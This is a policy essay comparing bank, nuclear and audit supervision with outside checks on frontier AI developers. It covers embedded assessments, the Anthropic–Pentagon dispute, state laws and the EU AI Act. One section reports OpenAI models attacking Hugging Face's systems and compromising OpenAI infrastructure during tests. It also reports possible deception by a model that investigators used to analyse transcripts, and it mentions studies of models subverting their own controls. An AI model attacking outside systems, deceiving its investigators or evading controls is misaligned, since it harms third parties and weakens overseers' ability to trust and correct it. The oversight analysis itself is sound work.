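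GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) describes two causes of regulatory capture that don't involve job offers. The first is "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see things as the industry does, usually because they share its education or experience. An examiner can accept an executive's plausible explanation without being corrupt, as one did at Wells Fargo. The second is funding. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank that dislikes its examiners can switch to a state charter and pay a different agency.

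The usual safeguard against job offers influencing examiners is a cooling-off period. Federal law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the agency, but not from joining a rival. Wills suggests several years. A long ban covering every frontier AI developer would rule out most of the obvious employers, so it might deter the people a supervisor most needs to hire. An agency also needs to know where its employees go when they leave. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC had no process for asking departing employees about their next jobs, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020). The FDIC therefore couldn't easily tell which former employees' workpapers to review again.

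Bank supervisors rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to a bank. The OCC moves the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* explains that the FDIC rotates its examiners in charge but not the case managers who oversee large banks. In 2024 GAO recommended that the FDIC rotate case managers too, and the FDIC disagreed. The agency loses some knowledge of the bank with each rotation, and that loss would be worse at an AI developer whose systems change every few months.

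Wills also lists moving examiners' work off-site, away from the company's staff, as a remedy, but the studies found that banks took more risk when their supervisors were farther away. Another remedy, the horizontal review of several companies at once, doesn't have this drawback. It helps less if every company has the same weakness, which is a real possibility among a handful of AI developers that hire from one another.

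GAO examined the OCC most closely, which then supervised more than 1,300 institutions. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that examiners did not have to record the internal discussions behind important decisions, such as whether to issue an MRA, and had to delete drafts of key documents. If a senior official removed a finding after a call from the bank, the file might not show that this had happened. The OCC also didn't check its own records of conflicts of interest when assembling examination teams. It judged its overall risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated.

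The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three. It has since carried out seven. Its examiners must now write down why a proposed MRA did not reach the final letter to the bank. This is probably the most useful change, because an inspector general can read the explanation years later. The OCC still refuses to track informal recommendations to banks, and as of October 2024 it had not added conflict checks to its staffing process.

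Supervision can be weak because examiners have no rule to enforce, and this can look much like capture. GAO's 2024 review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank found that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards on corporate governance and risk management, which GAO thought might have delayed tougher action against the bank.

### Who can dismiss the supervisor

Rotating examiners doesn't address who controls the people running the agency. The President nominates the NRC's five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. By statute, the President may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission, without citing any of these grounds. The commission approved its large cut in inspections in March 2026. The dismissal doesn't prove that politics caused the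 cut, since the NRC's staff had proposed most of it and Congress had asked for more efficient oversight, but the remaining commissioners knew that they could be dismissed too.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board members and has been able to remove them at will since 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down their protection from removal without cause. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC also approves the PCAOB's budget, which it set at about $362 million for 2026, down from about $400 million.

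In June 2026 the Supreme Court made this kind of control the general rule. Its 6–3 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a ninety-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but the NRC also issues binding rules and decides cases against private companies, so its commissioners have probably lost their protection too.

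In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. It is also unclear whether the President can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency's head appoints. If he can, even officials well below the head could have weaker protection from dismissal.

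The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of board members to be present for a decision, or a majority large enough that at least one member from the minority party must agree. Such rules could stop a supervisor from harassing a company, but not from doing too little, because a board that can't reach a decision doesn't examine anyone. Preventing neglect requires a duty written into law, like the requirement that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission test the guards at nuclear plants every three years, and someone willing to sue when the agency stops complying.

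Every way of funding a supervisor exposes it to pressure. The NRC collects fees from nuclear plant owners but needs Congress to approve its spending each year, so legislators can underfund it. The OCC can spend its fees without that approval, which leaves it less exposed to pressure from Congress but more dependent on the banks it supervises. A fee set by law that developers owed regardless of which supervisor they chose would reduce both pressures, though Congress could still change the law.

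### What confidentiality can hide

The secrecy that encourages bankers to speak frankly to examiners could also protect an examiner who dropped a serious finding as a favor or threatened a bank over something outside the agency's business.

In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent confidential letters asking banks to pause or hold off on cryptocurrency activities. The public could read and debate the letters only after Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, backed a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The industry saw them as part of a campaign to cut it off from banking, while defenders considered them ordinary caution about a volatile business in which several companies did collapse in those years.

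Inspectors general can read confidential files without publishing them, which is how the FDIC's inspector general found the gaps in the agency's IT examinations. But their jobs are not secure either. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed inspectors general at more than a dozen agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

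Congress can hold hearings and send in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress rather than the President. This can take years. GAO published its findings on the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in January 2019, and the OCC didn't show GAO the new documentation rules until October 2022. Courts can act faster and issue orders, but only if somebody sues. A company that will face the same examiners next year has good reason not to sue, and outsiders seldom know enough to bring a case.

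### When the government wants the technology

Government officials could misuse very powerful models just as a developer's senior staff could, and officials also control armies and prosecutors. An authority with deep access to every frontier developer could end up helping those officials concentrate power.

Suppose examiners are checking whether executives at Northfield AI can misuse the research cluster, and they read the logs of an unreleased model. They learn that the model is unusually good at finding people from small amounts of data, and that Northfield has trained it to refuse mass surveillance. An intelligence agency that saw their notes would know which model to ask for and which safeguard to have removed. If Northfield refused, the supervisor could find fault with its access controls, which are never perfect, and each step could look like routine oversight.

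Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only if nothing else would work, it could achieve its aim, and that aim outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. Two disputes in 2026 make the danger easier to judge.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that it did so after reviewing national security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government. Access began to return on July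 1, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never told the company why it had imposed the controls. The government may have had a sound reason that it couldn't disclose, and eighteen days is not long for a security review. But without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether this was a careful review or a show of force, especially since the government was already fighting the company in court.

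### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

That fight began over a contract in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, which US defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that keeps a supplier out of military systems. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products,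 and the formal designation followed on March 3.

The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which have so far disagreed:

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the Pentagon acted | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
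| Security risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Enough evidence that Claude might not perform as the military needed |
| Procedure | Unlawful, since Anthropic got no hearing beforehand | Lawful, since Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to respond |
| Result | For Anthropic on almost every claim | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The Pentagon argues that a military can't depend on a supplier that may refuse in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued over Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad. On free speech, the judges relied on the timing, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and the Pentagon acted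 only once negotiations failed (quoted in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Thayer, who supported the government in the case, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that national security must not put an end to judicial review, but argues that a supplier of critical technology can't keep control over lawful military uses.

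Anthropic replies that it was open about two limits and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, most of it about Anthropic's alleged backdoor access to deployed models, a claim the government later backed away from. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In the version built for national security users, the two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked, but objected to the punishment that went with the choice.

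The refused contract term gave the Pentagon a legitimate reason to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why the administration extended the ban to other agencies, or why it threatened to compel supply from a company it was about to call a danger. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, concluded that the statute didn't authorize the exclusion.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that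 the full court would probably agree to hear it.

Officials didn't need a supervisor's access to take either action. Supporters of supervision can fairly conclude that keeping examiners out wouldn't protect developers from the government, which already has strong powers over them. But the disputes also show how quickly officials will use those powers against a developer that resists, and examiners' files would give them more information to use.

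### Limits on the supervisor's power

Congress could restrict examinations to a narrow purpose, such as preventing insiders from stealing or misusing models, and forbid any other use of what examiners learn. But the strength of that limit would depend on how judges read it, as the supply-chain law shows. That law defines the risk as sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to disrupt it, and the D.C. Circuit applied it to a supplier that had openly refused a contract term. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the result troubling for contractors generally.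 A tighter definition would help, but an examiner who checks for stolen models and finds bribery needs some freedom to investigate it. Each narrowing therefore removes part of the reason for having an outsider set the scope.

A second protection is to separate examiners from the officials who buy AI and those who decide which models companies may release. Examiners then could not trade a good report for a contract, and buyers could not read the examiners' files. Tax law has a similar barrier, which restricts what the Internal Revenue Service may share with other agencies. In April 2025 the Treasury nevertheless agreed to give immigration authorities taxpayers' addresses, and that November a federal judge found that the sharing had probably broken the law. After *Slaughter*, the heads of the agencies on both sides of such a barrier would usually answer to the same President. Even an effective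 barrier would need an emergency exception, because an examiner who finds that an executive is about to copy a dangerous model must be able to get someone to stop it. Officials could abuse that exception too.

With more than one supervisor, a company or a worried examiner can turn to another. Federal bank examiners were tougher than state examiners on the same banks, so a second supervisor can expose leniency. It can also expose abuse, especially if one of the supervisors belongs to a state, because the President can't dismiss state officials. But each extra supervisor is another possible source of leaks. Congress could also override state law, and federal officials could classify the most important evidence and keep the state's examiners from seeing it.

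Anthropic's experience suggests that quick judicial review is a limited safeguard. The supply-chain law gives a company 60 days to go directly to the appeals court. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered Anthropic's case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" against having judges manage military technology during a war. The court decided the case in September, nearly seven months after the designation. The export order ended in less than three weeks, before a court could normally have reached a full judgment. Congress could set deadlines and require the government to show judges its evidence in private. Making judges less deferential about national security would be much harder, and developers might still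 prefer a quiet settlement to a lawsuit.

Finally, after each examination ends, a supervisor could publish which subjects it chose, why, and who asked for them. Readers could see whether one company was examined five times in the year it quarreled with the White House while its rivals were examined once each, or whether nobody had looked at executives' accounts for three years. If the supervisor published too early, insiders would learn where examiners were not looking, so it would have to wait, perhaps for a year. Because the record would cover only what examiners set out to check, it would not reveal a telephone call in which an official mentioned the next examination while asking for a favor.

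## Who sets the scope of outside checks on AI developers now

No US agency has the right to enter a frontier AI developer and examine whatever it chooses, as bank examiners can at a bank. Most outside scrutiny of these companies in 2026 was voluntary, on terms they negotiated with nonprofit research groups. State and European laws have begun to add duties that developers can't negotiate away.

The newest voluntary check is the embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a review in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. Before 2026, outside evaluators had mostly tested models remotely, with the same kind of access as customers. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they reveal little about how the company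 uses it or who monitors that use.

### The first two embedded assessments

METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor the AI agents that do its internal work. According to Charnock and colleagues, the assessment found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That is a good result for three weeks of one person's work, but the assessment covered only monitoring software and did not examine the people who run the company.

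The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal tests attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail, which makes it the easiest voluntary check to compare with a supervisor's examination.

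OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. The two sides then agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published as suitable for this kind of investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the models' behavior. That was a fair question, but it could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

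The agreement left out several matters that a supervisor would probably have wanted to examine:

- whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen during training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

The chosen dates also excluded related behavior during training, which went back to May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after July 13. The investigators could therefore report on what the models had done, but not on how well the company had prevented it or responded to it.

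OpenAI also controlled access. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said wasn't available to its own researchers either. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure for data, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice when gaps in the data became clear. Wijk and colleagues describe the company as generous, but the investigators' access depended on its continued cooperation.

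For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of the models' activity, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion, so they couldn't see what the search had missed. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then randomly picked 100 of the messages the models had exchanged and looked for the transcript behind each one. From the results, they estimated that the models in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Comparing two records this way would expose a deleted login, though here both records came from OpenAI.

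Three people couldn't read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. A bank examiner would be unlikely to let a colleague of someone under investigation summarize the files. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the model's work and acknowledged that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

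OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. It had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general, and they marked the redactions that mattered, including one about how the main model was trained. They disclosed that they had also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000.

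### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this "unilaterally", and compared the evaluators to supervisors embedded in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Anthropic and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

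Amodei's proposal went well beyond testing models and included verifying whether a company keeps its commitments. An evaluator who does this is examining the company's conduct, which is closer to what a bank supervisor does.

An obvious weakness of the comparison with banking is that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas under section 481 a national bank can't dismiss its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, both for this reason and because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

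The point about revocable authority is right. The charge of closeness is harder to assess, because METR's published work has been quite critical. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, framing and questions made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that. But social ties may still influence which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, and criticism on the questions it did ask doesn't rule out that influence.

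### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic began carrying out its commitment a month later. On October 15, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

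Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR's reviews in the fall of 2026 show how much an outsider can say under a voluntary agreement and how much can be left out. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. In October METR published a review of the section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling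 out misalignment". METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This matters because crossing a threshold is one of the few events that are supposed to change what a company does under a voluntary framework.

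METR based that review on a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

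Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. Bank examination reports are confidential too, but a bank supervisor can still order the bank to act on the evidence. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so its influence depends largely on persuading outsiders, who have to take most of the evidence on trust.

### Who pays

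METR's policy is not to accept payment for these assessments. On its home page, it lists partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says the companies have provided access and tokens (the units in which developers meter model use), which METR uses for its research. It therefore has no fee to lose by publishing a harsh report, but it could lose access it needs for much of its other work.

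Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a more conventional arrangement. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic has hired the firm to test new models and safeguards from inside the company and will pay for the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

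Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It isn't obvious how Accenture meets the requirement of operational independence, given how much of its work it does with Anthropic's software. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. In Gujarat, the researchers themselves set up the central fund that paid the auditors.

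### The pilots at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published enough of their terms to show how the agreements work.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes four areas of study, all of which concern whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. The group will look at training, tests and how OpenAI uses models internally, within limits on what it may access. Apollo insisted on the right to explain those limits in public.

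Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot that was due to start in early December. Its subject is the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* answers most of the eight questions directly:

- OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
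- Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and a large number of past transcripts.
- It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
- It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
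- Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a part of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety independently of management.

Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, which are the models that outsiders know least about and that a senior insider could most easily misuse unnoticed. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, so findings about these models can reach beyond the executives, though not outside the organization.

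Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics have said the same about the whole program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the program falls short of what Altman promised. He thinks it may satisfy the weaker White House Accord.

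OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company and Transluce also plan to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. Judging the program only by its first six weeks would be unfair, and customers might reasonably worry if a company promised complete access on the first day.

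Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved beforehand, a rule that would be a problem even in a longer program. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. NPR reports that assessors can ask to speak with more people, and that OpenAI has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. For most technical questions the rule is only an inconvenience. But employees supplied the warnings at Wells Fargo and KPMG, and an employee who wanted to report a senior executive would be unlikely to do so if the company had to join the conversation.

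### What the states require

On January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became the first state law aimed at frontier developers to take effect. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. They must also send that office regular summaries of how they assess the risks from using their models internally.

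SB 53 doesn't require an outside examination. The framework it requires must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the developer chooses the third parties and what they examine. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law's main duties begin.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state. This office is probably the existing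 US body most likely to start routinely asking its own questions, because its parent department already employs examiners. But the act, like California's, relies mainly on what developers disclose.

Illinois went further with SB 315. Its main provision, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent ..." with the section that sets out their safety duties. One of those duties is to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards.

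The Illinois audit requirement is much like the one that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposes on public companies. The legislature requires the audit and sets its subject, so a developer can't decline it. The word "retain" implies that the developer still hires the auditor, and so presumably pays for the audit. But an accounting firm auditing a public company applies accounting rules that neither it nor its client wrote, while an auditor in Illinois has to check compliance with a law that centers on a framework the developer wrote.

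Suppose Northfield promises in its framework to review every quarter who can copy its unreleased models. The auditor can ask for the four reviews and check that they took place. If Northfield promises only "appropriate access controls", the auditor has much less to test, and if the framework doesn't mention the chief technology officer, the auditor may never check that officer's account. Northfield could therefore pass an honest audit by promising little. Legislators could make that harder by specifying what a framework must contain, but each requirement would leave companies less freedom to try better methods.

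### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's powers are the closest thing to supervisor scoping that now exists for general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Because it has had this enforcement power for only four months, there is little record of its use to judge.

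Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer has complied with the act. It can also do so to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The office can demand access to the model, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

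Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the developer doesn't choose the examiner or the questions, as it can in a voluntary pilot. But the article covers only the evaluation of a model. It doesn't give officials a right to work in the developer's offices or question its staff, as the NRC's and the OCC's rules do. The act also applies mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover a model used only inside a San Francisco laboratory, however heavily the developer uses it.

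The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, brings more of the company's conduct into scope. Its signatories promise to define which attackers their security must withstand, including insiders. They also promise to have qualified independent evaluators, whom they normally choose themselves, test their riskiest models. A developer is exempt from this testing if it searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

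That exception may matter because few groups can do this work. METR, which depends on developers for access, also provides technical assistance to the AI Office. Such overlap is probably unavoidable while expertise is scarce. But if the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, some of them may need the same developer's cooperation for their next project.

### The US testing framework

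An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper a developer can refuse without penalty.

In practice, participation may not be voluntary. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in all but name, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models in the same month. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would presumably consider both events.

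Outsiders can't tell how the government decides what to test, how it chooses its samples or what happens after a bad result. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials were still declining to disclose how the framework worked. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, but that reason doesn't extend to the general subjects or the procedure. Unless the government publishes those, outsiders can't distinguish a framework that is too weak from one that officials use to pressure a disfavored company.

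The framework also applies only when a developer plans to release a model, so it wouldn't cover a model like the one Anthropic's staff use heavily but the company doesn't plan to release.

### Models, companies and executives

The table compares the arrangements that involve an outside examination. It omits California's and New York's laws because they mostly require developers to report on themselves.

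| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 92 | US pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly checks | Models and company conduct | The company's tests of its models | Company conduct | Models | Models |
| Who sets the scope? | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Transluce and OpenAI, by agreement | The legislature, then the developer's framework | The Commission | The government, on unpublished terms |
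| Who picks the examiner? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | The developer | The Commission | The government |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee, OpenAI covers computing | Probably the developer | The Commission | Probably the government |
| What access is guaranteed? | Employee-like, while Anthropic agrees | Listed items, and OpenAI decides on the rest | Probably whatever the audit contract provides | The model and its source code, by law | None |
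| Who selects the samples? | METR, from what it can reach | Transluce, from what OpenAI supplies | Probably the auditor | The Commission or its experts | Probably the government |
| Who receives the findings? | Anthropic, then the public after redactions | OpenAI's safety committee in full, the public in part | The audit duty alone doesn't settle this | The Commission | The government |
| What follows from them? | Public criticism | Appeal to the safety committee, public criticism | Probably state enforcement | Fines, or restriction or recall of the model | Nothing formally |
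| Who checks the examiner? | No public body | No public body | No counterpart to the PCAOB | The EU's courts | Congress and the courts |

No arrangement combines a bank examiner's access with a bank supervisor's power to act. METR has the best view of company conduct but no power to change it. The Commission can impose a heavy fine, but its power to evaluate covers models rather than company conduct.

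None of them specifically covers misuse by executives either. The assessments at OpenAI examine how models behave and whether the company's tests would detect it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments start with monitoring of AI agents, limits on their permissions, and model alignment, and mention protecting model weights only as a later extension. These priorities are understandable after a summer in which AI agents attacked another company, but an evaluator could follow them fully without checking whether the chief technology officer can copy a model and edit the log.

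METR could come across such a problem at Anthropic, since its team has laptops on the company's network and colleagues who may tell them about it. Charnock et al. note that developers may worry that embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties. Amodei's commitment to let evaluators verify safety practices could also cover senior staff, if Anthropic adopted a practice that restricted them. So far the company has only recommended such restrictions to the industry as a whole.

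California's SB 53 comes closest to treating executives as possible suspects. The framework it requires must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized copying or changes by people inside or outside the company. That wording includes executives, although a chief executive may be able to authorize the copying. Large developers must also give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. Officers and directors normally see these reports every quarter, but the company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. Northfield could therefore withhold a report about its chief technology officer from that officer, but the rule doesn't require it to, and no outside examiner would have a duty to investigate the report.

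## Which features could be used for frontier AI developers

The supervision of banks, reactors and audit firms depends on conditions that are easy to overlook. For example, a bank can't operate without a charter, and a reactor can't move abroad. Applying a feature of this supervision to AI developers may achieve little if the condition it depends on is missing. Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown of the Wharton School have written about the "lessons (and anti-lessons)" of bank supervision for AI in a series in the newsletter *The Road to Accountable AI*. Nuclear and audit supervision also offer both lessons and anti-lessons.

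### Getting in and choosing where to look

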